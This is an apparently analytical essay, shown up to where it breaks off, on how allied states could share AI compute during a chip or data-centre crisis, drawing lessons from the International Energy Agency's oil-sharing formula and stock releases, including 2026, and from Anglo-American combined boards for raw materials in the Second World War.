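# Rules for sharing scarce compute among allies during a supply crisis

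## What compute is, and how allies could run short of it

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. It comes from specialised processors called AI chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. A few firms make the chips, and most of the data centres that house them are in the United States. A war, a blockade or the failure of one supplier could therefore leave many states short at the same time. Allies among them would have to decide how to share what remains, and no treaty sets rules for doing so. Governments have faced the same problem with oil, raw materials, vaccines and reactor fuel, not always with rules written in advance. Some writers on compute would give a state its share only if it kept safety commitments that others could check, a condition also found in arrangements for supplying reactor fuel.

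### Where AI chips come from

An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers. Training adjusts the numbers until the model's output improves. Running the model means multiplying and adding them billions of times to produce each answer. AI chips do many of these calculations at once, which makes them far faster than ordinary processors. Because chips differ in power, researchers count them in "H100-equivalents", named after an Nvidia chip from 2023. According to Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, the world's stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

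Nvidia, a Californian company, designed the chips behind more than 60% of that total, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. All three rely on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make their chips. TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Stanford HAI finds that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC in turn depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the most advanced ones. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, names ASML, TSMC and Nvidia as the chokepoints where policy can shape who has access to compute.

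The finished chip combines the processor with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed the processor data fast enough to keep it busy. The memory industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s and now has three main ones, Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory on one base, and TSMC dominates that step as well. Epoch AI, a research group that gathers data on the AI industry, tracks consumption of processors, memory and packaging in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

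A finished chip needs a building, cooling and a great deal of electricity to run. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States, and 42 months in Germany, where the grid is badly congested. In North America, delivery of large transformers alone takes more than two years on average. According to CNAS, a new chip factory takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. A state that loses any of these cannot buy a replacement in the time most emergencies allow.

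### Two kinds of shortage

If a blockade closed Taiwan's ports or TSMC's factories lost power, chip deliveries would stop. Installed compute, meaning the chips already running in data centres elsewhere, would do as much work as before, but users would lose the growth they get from new chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that pace, a twelve-month halt would leave users with a third of the compute they would otherwise have had by the end of it.

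The supply of working chips would also shrink, probably slowly, as chips failed and operators could not replace them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that companies replace chips and servers every three to six years. Companies make some of these replacements by choice. Meta, unable to buy enough new servers, has already extended the planned life of some older data centres.

If a shortage instead begins with the data centres or their power supply, current use falls at once, as services stop and training runs halt. New chips are little help to a state in this position, since it has nowhere to plug them in. It needs time on installed compute somewhere else, which its users can reach over a network. Allies would therefore have to share running machines, rather than the future deliveries they would share in a shortage of new chips.

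Oil, the good for which states have the most elaborate sharing rules, does not divide in this way. Oil is used up when it is burned, so an importer needs a constant flow. If that flow stops, consumption must fall as soon as stocks run out. Governments can guard against this by storing oil in good years, and members of the International Energy Agency drew on such stocks in 2026. An AI chip is more like a power station, because it keeps producing for years after its supplier has disappeared.

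A government could stockpile chips, which would still work after storage but would fall behind newer ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months. At that rate, a reserve that matched the world's best system when purchased would have a quarter of the best system's performance eighteen months later. But stored chips would stop losing value this way in the emergency they were bought for, because better ones would no longer be arriving. A mild version of this occurred in early 2026, when new chips were scarce and the H100 rented for more than it had several years before, according to CNAS. Most of the cost of a reserve would fall in years when nobody needs it, and there could be many such years.

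Computing time cannot be stored, so an hour in which a chip sits idle is lost. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a modern 100-megawatt data centre earns nearly $200 million a month in revenue, which is roughly what its owner would forgo by keeping it idle for an emergency. A state that wants a reserve against the loss of its data centres has to hold something else, most plausibly a claim on machines that other people are using.

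### The warnings of 2026

Both kinds of shortage came closer in 2026. In early March, during the war between the United States and Iran, drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services, which rents computing to other companies. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported the company's statement that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates, that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain, and that it expected recovery to be prolonged. Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reported that the outages affected banks and payment services. Later that month, drone activity disrupted the Bahrain service again. According to Arab News' *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026), Amazon was helping affected customers move to its servers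 elsewhere.

These reports describe a loss of ordinary cloud computing more than of AI compute, and the loss was small on a world scale. It matters because a data centre full of AI chips is no harder to hit, and Iran's military publicly threatened one, OpenAI's Stargate project in the UAE. As customers moved to other servers, Amazon shared out its remaining capacity among them, across borders, without needing an agreement between governments. This worked because Amazon had spare capacity elsewhere. In a larger attack or a tighter market, some customers would have had to go without.

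The same war threatened the supply of new chips. Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz cut off shipments of helium and liquefied natural gas. Chip factories use helium for cooling and for flushing out chemicals, and they have no viable substitute for it. Liquefied natural gas fuels more than 40% of Taiwan's power plants. Taiwan held about 11 days of strategic gas supplies and no helium stockpile, Tom's Hardware reported in *Taiwanese chip makers call on government to stockpile helium, liquid natural gas*. Its chipmakers had a few weeks of their own inventory and were starting to run short by the third week of the war. They asked the government to build state reserves.

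A two-week ceasefire then eased the pressure. In April, Epoch AI judged in *Geopolitics of AI* that even a prolonged Hormuz crisis would probably not derail the growth of compute, though it could slow the building of data centres and disrupt Gulf investment. That seems a fair reading of this episode, but it is less reassuring about the next one. The weak point was a cheap gas that few people outside the industry had thought about, and allies monitoring only finished chips would have noticed the trouble late.

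In May, CNAS documented a shortage that arose without a war, because demand had outgrown what factories could make. TSMC's chief executive had said the previous November that customers wanted about three times what the company could produce. Its lines for the most advanced AI chips were running near or above their planned capacity, partly because it was putting off maintenance, and customers had booked its next generation of production through 2028. Some memory prices rose more than sixfold in 2025. Much of CNAS's evidence consists of statements by executives, and sellers have reasons to describe their products as scarce. Rising rental prices for old chips are stronger evidence of a shortage.

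The important finding for allies is that the industry had no spare capacity. If a blockade had come that spring, there would have been no idle factories anywhere to make up any of the loss.

By late November the talk had turned to a glut. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an issue of a newsletter on the industry, gathers the figures:

- SpaceX, which rents out Nvidia chips, cut its prices for small clusters of recent chips by 20% to 35%.
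- The AI company Anthropic declined to renew its lease on about 50,000 older ones.
- JPMorgan expected shipments of new AI chips to rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". MacCarthy (2026) argues in *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers* that the shortage was always temporary and that the industry is overbuilding as the railways did.

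Other evidence suggests that compute could remain scarce. Nvidia indicated in late August that production in 2027 could fall about $100 billion short of demand, as Martin reported in *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (2026). The later price cuts weaken that forecast, but rents for one widely used Nvidia chip, the B200, were still up 48% since late August. The market has cooled from a peak, and it is unclear whether it will keep cooling. A glut would ease the first months of a crisis, since there would be unsold servers to hand out, but it would not reduce the dependence on Taiwan.

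### Who has the compute

Epoch AI's latest figures, reported on 27 October 2026 and based on customs records and production data, show that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The rest of the world has roughly 18%, some of it in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, outside the usual circle of American allies. Epoch AI's earlier count of large chip clusters, for May 2025, showed a similar split, with about three-quarters in the United States, 15% in China, and marginal amounts in Germany, Japan and France.

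Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share in 2025 below 5%. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less computing power than one site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no publicly known large concentration of AI chips in operation.

Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Because American firms also build most of the data centres that receive exported chips, an ally may host machines it does not own.

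*Trends in AI Supercomputers* points out that a machine's location and ownership don't determine who uses it, because customers can rent many of these systems remotely. A company in Milan can run its models in Virginia, so in normal times countries with few machines can use more compute than their national shares suggest. In a crisis, location would matter a great deal because the host government has legal power over the building. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that this government might throttle or cut off foreign access just when others need it most.

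The United States also depends on its allies. It holds most of the installed compute but could not add to it for long without Taiwan. South Korea has hardly any large AI data centres, yet two of the three main memory makers are Korean, and the Netherlands has the chip-equipment maker ASML. If a sharing rule covered only machines already running, it would amount to a request for American generosity, but several allies have something to trade when it also covers new chips.

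### How chips are shared out now

Without any rule, who gets compute depends heavily on price. In recent years, AI companies got their chips by outbidding smartphone makers for space in TSMC's factories. Researchers and small firms are the first to drop out, because small customers pay more than large ones. Before SpaceX's cut, renters of small clusters paid $15 or more per chip per hour, while large customers such as Anthropic and Google paid about $10 to $12.

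Long contracts take much of the supply off the market. CNAS found that so much processor and memory capacity was under contract that more was "unavailable at any price". Nvidia has gone further than most buyers, paying suppliers to expand and reserving capacity at nearly every stage of its supply chain through 2028 (Uko, 2026, *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*). A buyer who gives up reserved capacity may not get it back. When carmakers cancelled chip orders early in the COVID-19 pandemic, factories gave the capacity to other customers, and the shortage cost the car industry an estimated $210 billion in 2021.

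Installed compute also changes hands by contract. SpaceX rented an entire data centre, Colossus 1, to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, 2026), and either side can end SpaceX's rental contracts on 90 days' notice. This is an encouraging precedent for designing a sharing rule because it shows that a very large block of running compute can pass from one user to another by agreement, without moving any chips.

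When price and contracts don't settle who gets scarce supply, the seller decides. TSMC turned down requests for more capacity from Nvidia and from Broadcom, which designs chips with Google, while reserving some for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices. Nvidia makes similar choices about its chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has always kept a close eye on how the company divides them among cloud providers, according to The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*. In March 2026, when regulation stalled sales to China of an older chip, the H200, Nvidia moved the factory capacity to a newer model that American firms had ordered. Huang has also financed smaller cloud companies in the hope of winning loyal customers, as Tangermann described in *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose* (2026),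 drawing on *Wall Street Journal* reporting. That article's suggestion that Nvidia kept its chips scarce to hold prices up remains speculation.

An ally's need does not determine how many chips it gets. European buyers, for instance, buy on the open market with no guarantee of supply, as Constantin noted in *Nvidia's Huang expects to sell twice as many chips next year* (2026). Governments are involved mainly through American export licences, which determine whether certain foreign buyers may have the chips at all, but not how a short supply is divided among those who may.

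### Five questions for a sharing rule

Any scheme to put something else in the market's place, even for a few months, has to answer five questions.

1. What triggers it? The trigger may be a measured loss of supply or a decision by governments. Compute would need at least two measures, since a halt in deliveries leaves current use untouched and the loss of a data centre does not. Prices alone would be a poor guide, given how far rents moved during 2026 without any physical loss of chips.

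2. What do the allies share? They could divide new chips, time on installed compute, or inputs such as memory and helium. A state whose data centres are in ruins gains little from a promise of new chips.

3. How does the rule set each state's share? The usual method looks back to a base period, an earlier stretch of consumption or purchases, and calculates from it each state's entitlement, the portion of the scarce supply that the rule gives it. Past purchases would hand most of the chips to the United States, and a base period in early 2026 would also reward whoever had signed the longest contracts. Population or urgent need would give very different answers.

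4. Who decides? Governments could vote, or leave the matter to a formula or an international office. Companies own nearly all the machines and hold the contracts, so a decision among states has no effect until some government can make its own firms carry it out.

5. What happens to a state that refuses? The state with the most to give up is also the one that the others can least afford to punish. If the United States kept its data centres for its own users, its allies could withhold memory or lithography machines, and that would deepen the shortage for everyone.

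## Oil: the International Energy Agency's sharing formula and stock releases

Oil importers faced these questions after the 1973–74 crisis, when Middle Eastern supplies fell and prices soared. Until then the industrial countries had worked together mainly through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), where any one member could block a joint response. In November 1974 sixteen of these countries signed a treaty that set up the International Energy Agency (IEA). They promised to hold reserves, to cut consumption together in an emergency, and to send oil to whichever member had the largest shortfall.

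The IEA now has 32 members. Its sharing rules are still in force, but the members have never used them. Instead, they have released oil from their reserves onto the market six times since 1991. The latest and largest release began in March 2026.

### Reserves and triggers

The *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, in the current text on the Latvian law portal Likumi.lv, obliges each member to hold emergency reserves equal to 90 days of net oil imports, based on the previous calendar year (Article 2). The requirement began at 60 days and reached 90 in 1980, according to the IEA's official history of its first twenty years. Countries that export more oil than they import are exempt, and the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* lists Canada, Mexico and Norway as such countries. Governments may own the oil, set up an agency to hold it, or require companies to hold it. They may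 also count oil stored abroad if the host government has agreed not to block its transfer in an emergency.

Article 5 also requires each member to keep a plan ready for cutting oil consumption quickly. Each government chooses its own measures, and typical ones are speed limits, restrictions on weekend driving and fuel rationing.

Sharing across the whole group begins when the group loses, or expects to lose, oil supplies equal to at least 7% of its normal consumption. Every member must then cut its own consumption by 7%, and the members share out the oil that remains (Article 13). If the actual or expected loss reaches 12%, the required cut rises to 10% (Article 14). Normal consumption means consumption in the base period, which is the most recent four quarters after a one-quarter delay for collecting the data. The base period stays fixed throughout the emergency, so a member cannot raise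 its entitlement by burning more oil once the crisis has begun.

Members draw on reserves to cover any shortfall left after they cut consumption. A supply loss of exactly 7% leaves no shortfall. An 11% loss leaves 4% of normal consumption to come from reserves, but a 12% loss leaves only 2% because it triggers the larger cut. A member with more than 90 days of reserves may use the surplus instead of cutting consumption (Article 16). Once half the required reserves are gone, the members must meet to consider harsher measures.

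### How the formula divides the oil

Article 7 sets each member's entitlement, which the treaty calls its supply right. The calculation has four steps:

1. Permitted consumption = base-period consumption, less the 7% or 10% cut.
2. Group shortfall = the permitted consumption of all members − the oil available to the group.
3. Reserve drawdown = group shortfall × (the member's required reserve ÷ all members' required reserves).
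4. Supply right = permitted consumption − reserve drawdown.

Officials then compare each member's supply right with the oil it has from its own wells and from the imports that still arrive. A member with less than its supply right has an allocation right to the difference, and a member with more has an allocation obligation to give up the difference.

Suppose the group consists of three countries. A consumes 10 units of oil a day, B consumes 6 and C consumes 4. A produces most of its oil and imports the other 4 units, B imports all 6 of its units, and C imports 3. A blockade then cuts off 2 units a day, all bound for B. The group has lost 2 units out of 20, or 10%, so the 7% trigger applies.

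| Units a day | A | B | C | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal consumption | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 |
| Normal imports | 4 | 6 | 3 | 13 |
| Supply after the loss | 10 | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| Permitted consumption | 9.30 | 5.58 | 3.72 | 18.60 |
| Reserve drawdown | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Supply right | 9.12 | 5.30 | 3.58 | 18.00 |
| Receives (+) or gives up (−) | −0.88 | +1.30 | −0.42 | 0 |

After the 7% cut, the three countries are allowed to consume 18.6 units in total, but only 18 are available, so the group is short by 0.6. The formula divides this shortfall in proportion to required reserves. Each country's required reserve is 90 days of its net imports, so the shares are proportional to net imports, at 4/13, 6/13 and 3/13. B therefore has a right to about 5.30 units. It has 4, so it receives 1.30 more, with 0.88 from A and 0.42 from C.

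Without sharing, B would have lost a third of its oil while A and C lost nothing. With sharing, all three consume 7% less than before and run down their reserves at the same rate. The reserves hold 1,170 units in total, so drawing 0.6 units a day would use up half of them in 975 days.

If B lost 3 units instead of 2, the group would be 15% short and everyone would have to cut consumption by 10%. B would receive 1.94 units, 1.31 from A and 0.63 from C.

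The arrangement is hardest on A. It has lost none of its own supply, yet it must reduce oil use by its drivers and factories and send almost a tenth of its oil elsewhere.

Article 17 provides a separate trigger for when one member's loss would force its consumption down by more than 7%, even if the group as a whole is well supplied. That member absorbs the first 7% itself and has an allocation right to the rest, which the others provide in proportion to their consumption. If B lost only 1 unit, the group would be 5% short and neither general trigger would apply. B would absorb 0.42 and claim 0.58, with A giving 0.41 and C giving 0.17. A and C would not have to cut consumption, since they may meet the obligation from reserves or by any other means. The same trigger covers a large region of a country if the region's oil market is poorly connected to the rest of the country's.

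### How sharing starts

The founders wanted sharing to start without a political decision, because the need for one had paralysed them in 1973–74. They gave the first move to the Secretariat, the IEA's permanent staff. Article 19 lays down the timetable:

1. The Secretariat consults oil companies and finds that a trigger loss has occurred, or that one is likely.
2. Within 48 hours a committee of senior national officials meets to check the figures. It has another 48 hours to report.
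3. Within 48 hours of that report, the Governing Board, on which every member has a seat, meets to review the finding.
4. The Board then has 48 hours to stop or change the measures. If it does neither, members must carry them out within 15 days.

According to the IEA's history, the longest possible delay is 24 days. Sharing goes ahead unless the Board votes to stop it, and the votes needed are hard to assemble. Each of the 30 countries in the treaty's voting table has three general votes, and another 100 votes are divided according to oil consumption, with 42 going to the United States. Stopping a general activation takes 60% of all votes and 68 of the 90 general votes, which means at least 23 countries. Rejecting a single country's claim takes votes from 27 of the 30 countries, so the claim stands if the claimant and three others do not vote against it.

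Sharing depends on a finding by the Secretariat, which has some discretion over whether to make one. It has to estimate how much oil the world has lost and how much of that loss will reach the members. In June 1980 Ulf Lantzke, the agency's first executive director, wrote to governments that losses from wars, natural disasters and politically motivated export cuts should count, but not those from strikes or ordinary market fluctuations, or any that would soon end. The Board later added this interpretation to its operating manual, so a 7% loss doesn't always lead to sharing.

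### Who moves the oil, and at what price

The treaty binds only governments, but oil companies own most of the oil and the ships, so the agency planned to work through about forty cooperating companies. These companies handled some 70% of internationally traded oil when the agency's history was written. They would first rearrange deliveries on their own, knowing which countries had allocation rights. If that fell short, the agency would ask them for voluntary offers and match sellers with buyers. Governments would order their companies to deliver only if a gap still remained.

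Even voluntary cooperation needed legal preparation, because oil companies that share data and agree on who supplies whom risk breaking competition law. In the United States, private parties can sue them for triple damages. Congress passed a special defence in 1975, but it expires every few years unless renewed, and it nearly lapsed during the Gulf crisis of 1990–91. European companies obtained a separate exemption.

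The receiving country pays for the oil. Under Article 10, the price is based on comparable commercial deals. For some years the IEA tried, through its manual, to keep it below the spot price, the price for immediate delivery, which rises fastest in a crisis. Companies objected, and governments came to doubt that companies would voluntarily sell to a buyer who paid less than others. Since 1994 the buyer and seller have negotiated the price, so a country with an allocation right is guaranteed a seller but must still be able to pay.

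The treaty has no formal penalties. The formula does account for members that neglect their duties, because it assumes that every country has made its cuts and holds its reserves. If B had let its reserves run out, it would still receive only 1.30 units and would have to manage on 5.30 instead of 5.58. But this works only against a country that needs oil. If A refused to give up its 0.88 units, it would face no punishment under the treaty, and the IEA's history relies on the argument that members would not want the whole system to collapse.

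### Sweden's request in 1979

Iran's oil exports almost stopped in December 1978, during the revolution. By March 1979 the IEA's members together had lost less than 7% of their oil supply, but some individual countries had probably lost more. The Governing Board agreed that members would reduce their demand by 2 million barrels a day, about 5% of consumption. It called this a political commitment rather than a legal one, and it set no national quotas. According to the agency's own history, both choices weakened the measure.

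Sweden, whose shortfall exceeded 7%, asked the Board in May to activate the single-country trigger. This was the only formal request for sharing in the agency's first twenty years. The Board found too little support for the request and told the Secretariat to investigate the case further.

The voting rule makes a country's claim almost impossible to refuse, but only after the Secretariat has made a finding. A country without a finding can take its case to the Board under Article 21, where it needs a majority in favour. Sweden appears to have been in this position, so its allies could refuse its claim by withholding their support, without assembling the large majority they would have needed after a finding.

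They had some reason to hesitate. The Secretariat traced Sweden's trouble to a severe winter, a technical fault that reduced Soviet deliveries, and Sweden's own price controls. Companies tend to avoid a market with capped prices when they can sell for more abroad, and other governments may not have wanted to make up for that with their own oil. In June several large oil companies said they were willing to consider helping, and the shortage then eased. Lantzke's letter the following year excluded market fluctuations and technical problems, which would have made a similar claim harder to win.

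Turkey came close to asking as well. It was short of money, a pipeline had closed, and its reserves were low. The agency was still looking for help when pipeline deliveries resumed in January 1981.

Meanwhile, prices doubled for everyone during 1979, to between $25 and $30 a barrel, and reached the $40 range late in 1980 after war between Iraq and Iran cut supply by another 4 million barrels a day. The group's supply loss never reached 7%. The members had built their system to deal with shortages, but high prices hurt them most.

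### The turn to stock releases

Governments concluded that they needed a simpler and quicker response. In December 1981 the Board agreed to meet promptly in any serious disruption, whatever its size, and to choose from a list of measures. In July 1984 it made stock releases the main measure. Members would agree on a total to release, each would decide its own contribution, and the oil would go on sale to any buyer. Unlike the sharing rules, this approach did not start automatically. The IEA's history acknowledges that it requires a political decision, and notes that the sharing rules remained available as a backup.

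A release can move oil in much the same way as the formula. In the earlier case, B loses 2 units a day. If the three countries replace the whole loss from reserves in proportion to consumption, A releases 1 unit, B releases 0.6 and C releases 0.4. B is still 1.4 units short and has to buy them, most naturally from A and C. Under the treaty it would have received 1.30 units. Unlike the treaty, a release does not require anyone to cut consumption or any government to order a company to supply a foreign customer. But nothing guarantees that the oil goes to B rather than to a richer buyer outside the group.

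Reserves also drain faster, at 2 units a day instead of 0.6. A would run out first, after 360 days, because its contribution depends on its large consumption, while its required reserve depends on its modest imports.

The first release came during the Gulf crisis. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, and the United Nations embargo that followed, took 4.3 million barrels a day off the market. Other producers made up most of the difference, and the Board waited five months. On 11 January 1991, days before the deadline for Iraq to withdraw, it adopted a plan to provide 2.5 million barrels a day, about 2 million from reserves and most of the rest from lower consumption. This time every country had its own figure, including 1,125,000 barrels a day for the United States, 350,000 for Japan and 187,000 for Germany. Finland, France and Iceland also took part, although they were not members. The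 executive director activated the plan on 17 January, the day the air campaign began.

In February 1995 the Board made sharing a last resort without changing the treaty. Even if a supply loss is large enough for sharing, members would normally use reserves and reduce consumption first. The Secretariat should also take any planned stock release into account when it reports whether the loss has reached the trigger, so a large enough release could prevent the finding that starts the automatic procedure.

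The history records no use of the sharing rules up to that point. The IEA's list of its emergency actions since then contains only joint stock releases: in 2005 after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita, in 2011 during the civil war in Libya, twice in 2022 after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and in 2026. The agency now expects consultations before a release to take a couple of days, and each member is supposed to contribute in proportion to its oil consumption. The agency says the benefit of the earlier releases was evident at the time, but it gives no estimate of that benefit.

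### The release of March 2026

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz stopped most of the oil leaving the Gulf and cut off the helium and gas that Taiwan's chipmakers depend on. On 11 March the IEA's 32 members agreed unanimously to make 400 million barrels of oil available. The country figures that the IEA (2026) published later that month total 426 million barrels, though they cover only 30 members.

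| Country | Million barrels | Source of the oil |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 172.2 | Government reserves, all crude |
| Japan | 79.8 | 54.0 from public reserves, 25.8 from companies |
| Canada | 23.6 | Extra production |
| South Korea | 22.5 | Not yet specified |
| Germany | 19.5 | Public reserves |
| France | 14.6 | Not yet specified |
| United Kingdom | 14.0 | Companies' required reserves |
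| Türkiye | 11.7 | Companies' required reserves |
| Spain | 11.6 | Companies' required reserves |
| Italy | 10.0 | Companies' required reserves |
| Twenty others | 46.7 | Mixed |

The United States and Japan pledged almost three-fifths of the total. About 28 million barrels were extra production promised by Canada and Mexico, which explains much of the gap between 426 million and 400 million. According to an earlier update from the IEA (2026), members in Asia and Oceania would make their oil available immediately, while those in Europe and the Americas would start at the end of March. The update also showed that the oil from the Americas was all crude, whereas about two-thirds of Europe's was refined products such as diesel.

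The release was a record, but it was small compared with the lost supply. The world had been using about 101 million barrels of oil a day, so 400 million barrels is roughly four days' supply. By mid-May more than 14 million barrels a day were shut in, and Gulf producers had lost a total of over a billion barrels, according to KeyFacts Energy's *A Deepening Crisis in Oil Markets and Beyond* (2026), which carried the IEA's monthly report. Members had released 325 million barrels by early October, or about 1.6 million a day since the decision, which is around a ninth of the daily loss in May. Commercial stocks and other reserves had to cover part of the difference. Daily Sabah's *Countries tapping into oil stocks at record pace* (2026) reported that global stocks fell by 129 million barrels in March and 117 million in April.

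The effect on prices is harder to judge. In the week after the decision, with Brent crude, the international benchmark, above $100 a barrel, the IEA's executive director, Fatih Birol, said that the release had helped to restrain the increase and called it a "buffer for now", as 2 News reported in *Oil Prices*. By mid-April benchmark prices were still near $100, and Birol was describing the releases as "not a solution", according to BOE Report (2026). More than 80 oil and gas facilities in the region had been damaged by then. Birol had organised the release, so he was not a neutral judge of it. Prices might well have gone higher without the extra oil, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

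By the summer, the flow of crude into refineries had recovered more than the flow of fuel out of them, and an IEA statement described the diesel and petrol markets as considerably tighter than the crude market. Releases slowed as Japan and South Korea found other supplies. In July the United States released 17 million barrels, about half as much as in June. The Oil & Gas Journal reported in *IEA: Emergency reserve withdrawals slow* that more than 100 million barrels of the March pledge had still not reached the market, and that most of this was crude, which could do little to relieve a diesel shortage.

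Diesel reached record prices in many countries in the autumn, after the wars in Iran and Ukraine had damaged refineries. President Trump warned that he might ban exports of American diesel unless other governments put more fuel on the market. On 2 October the G7 agreed to release 100 million barrels of diesel and crude over four months, according to AFP's *G7 agree to release '100 mn barrels' of diesel and crude* (2026). After the agreement, Trump said of the export ban that "we were never going to do it", according to Associated Press' *After threatening to ban U.S. exports of diesel fuel* (2026).

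Some of this oil may not have been new. Hürriyet Daily News noted in *IEA: 325 million barrels of oil from strategic reserves released* that the G7 did not say whether its 100 million barrels included the 75 million still owed from March. On 7 October the IEA's members agreed to speed up the remaining releases and to put diesel first. Abnett and Hansen (2026) reported in *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* that analysts and some governments doubted this meant a new 100 million barrels.

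The agency's next figures support the sceptics. Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026) reports that on 15 October the agency counted about 330 million barrels released and about 100 million to come. The total, about 430 million, is almost exactly what the countries had listed in March. The more useful part of the agreement was a plan to release over 20 million barrels of diesel as soon as possible.

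Governments could have released more oil. They still held about 1.1 billion barrels in public reserves, including more than 200 million of diesel, as Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels* (2026) reported. But a federal watchdog warned that the American stockpile, which had supplied the most, was ageing and shrinking and had no target size, according to Occhino's *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster* (2026).

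### Have governments avoided the formula?

A critic could conclude from this record that governments abandon binding rules as soon as the rules would require a sacrifice. Sweden's case is the best evidence. Its loss was above the trigger, but its allies still preferred not to act. The 1995 decision then made later claims less likely to get that far. The 2026 crisis also looks like the emergency the founders had in mind. A loss of 14 million barrels a day is about 14% of world consumption. If it had fallen on the members in proportion to their consumption, it would have passed even the 12% trigger, and each would have had to cut its oil use by a tenth.

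Reserves and ordinary trade may have made sharing unnecessary. This explanation is convincing for 1991, when the group's loss stayed below the trigger, other producers pumped more, and members held reserves worth about 170 days of net imports. In the example, B imports all its oil and loses a third of it, but a 90-day reserve would cover the entire loss for 270 days without outside help. Oil is also easy to ship and resell, so extra barrels sold in one country tend to lower prices in others.

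The reply is weaker for a country that cannot pay, as Turkey found in 1980, although the formula would not have solved that problem either, since oil shared under it is sold at the market price. The reply is also weaker for the diesel shortage of 2026. Most of the oil left in the March pledge was the wrong kind, and the member with diesel to export threatened to keep it at home. The threat may have been a bluff, but the treaty would not have prevented a ban, because members may restrict exports unless sharing is active. Even when sharing is active, the formula counts crude and refined products together, so a country could receive its full entitlement and still be short of diesel.

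The criticism seems right about the duty to share but too harsh about cooperation in general. Most members have held the reserves they promised, at considerable expense, and in 2026 they put more than 300 million barrels on the market within seven months. Each government had paid for these commitments in advance and could meet them with its own oil. Because the reserves are large, no government has yet had to order its companies to supply a neighbour while rationing fuel at home. Allies short of compute would have no similar reserves to draw on.

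## Raw materials: allied boards in the Second World War and the Korean War

Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941 and in early 1942 cut off 80% to 90% of the world's rubber, along with manila hemp from the Philippines and tin from Malaya and the Netherlands Indies. Reserves covered only part of what the United States and Britain lost, and American factories needed more of almost everything as they turned to war production. For almost four years, the two governments shared out what remained without a treaty or a general formula. Officials pooled their figures, bargained over each material, and relied on their own governments to carry out what they agreed.

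In 1951, when rearmament for the Korean War made metals scarce, a larger group of countries tried to share them by voluntary agreement.

### The combined boards

Roosevelt and Churchill set up joint boards for raw materials, munitions and shipping in January 1942, and added boards for production and food in June. The Combined Raw Materials Board had only two members. Its first annual report, *Combined Raw Materials Board* (1943), lists them as W. L. Batt, a vice-chairman of the War Production Board, which ran American war industry, and Sir Clive Baillieu, head of the British Raw Materials Mission in Washington. Officials had first planned a conference of at least thirteen people, most of them American. *Studies of Overseas Supply* (Hall and Wrigley, 1956), a British official history, suggests that such a conference would have been slow and that the Americans might have overwhelmed the British.

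Staff below the two members did most of the work. Britain had fifteen or more "commodity officers", who each handled one or more materials and worked in a room next to an American counterpart. Together they drew up a balance sheet of production, consumption and stocks, with forecasts of supply and need. Both governments exaggerated their needs in the first year or so, but did so less over time because actual consumption figures usually arrived every quarter and the next allocation could correct an inflated claim.

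The Munitions Assignments Board divided finished weapons as they left the factories. Its founding text, the *Joint Memorandum of the President and the Prime Minister* (1942), reproduced by the State Department's Office of the Historian, placed all British and American munitions in "a common pool". One board sat in Washington and another in London, both under the Combined Chiefs of Staff, the joint command of the two countries' armed forces. Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest adviser, chaired the Washington board, which included three officers from each country.

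Hall and Wrigley compare the board's work to an auction in which claimants bid with evidence of need. In its first year or so, the board made firm assignments only one month ahead, with provisional figures for two more, which complicated British planning. It also had to deal with hoarding, and for a time the US War Department took back weapons that a recipient had not shipped within 45 days.

### How a recommendation took effect

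Under the founding text, the raw materials board's recommendations "shall be carried out by all parts of the respective Governments". Roosevelt and Churchill did not use that wording for any of the other boards. It worked in London, where departments did not question an agreement backed by the Prime Minister and the War Cabinet, but it carried little weight in Washington. Soon after the board began work, a British message warned London that the board could not overrule the office in charge of Lend-Lease, the programme under which the United States supplied its allies without immediate payment. Unlike the board, that office answered to Congress.

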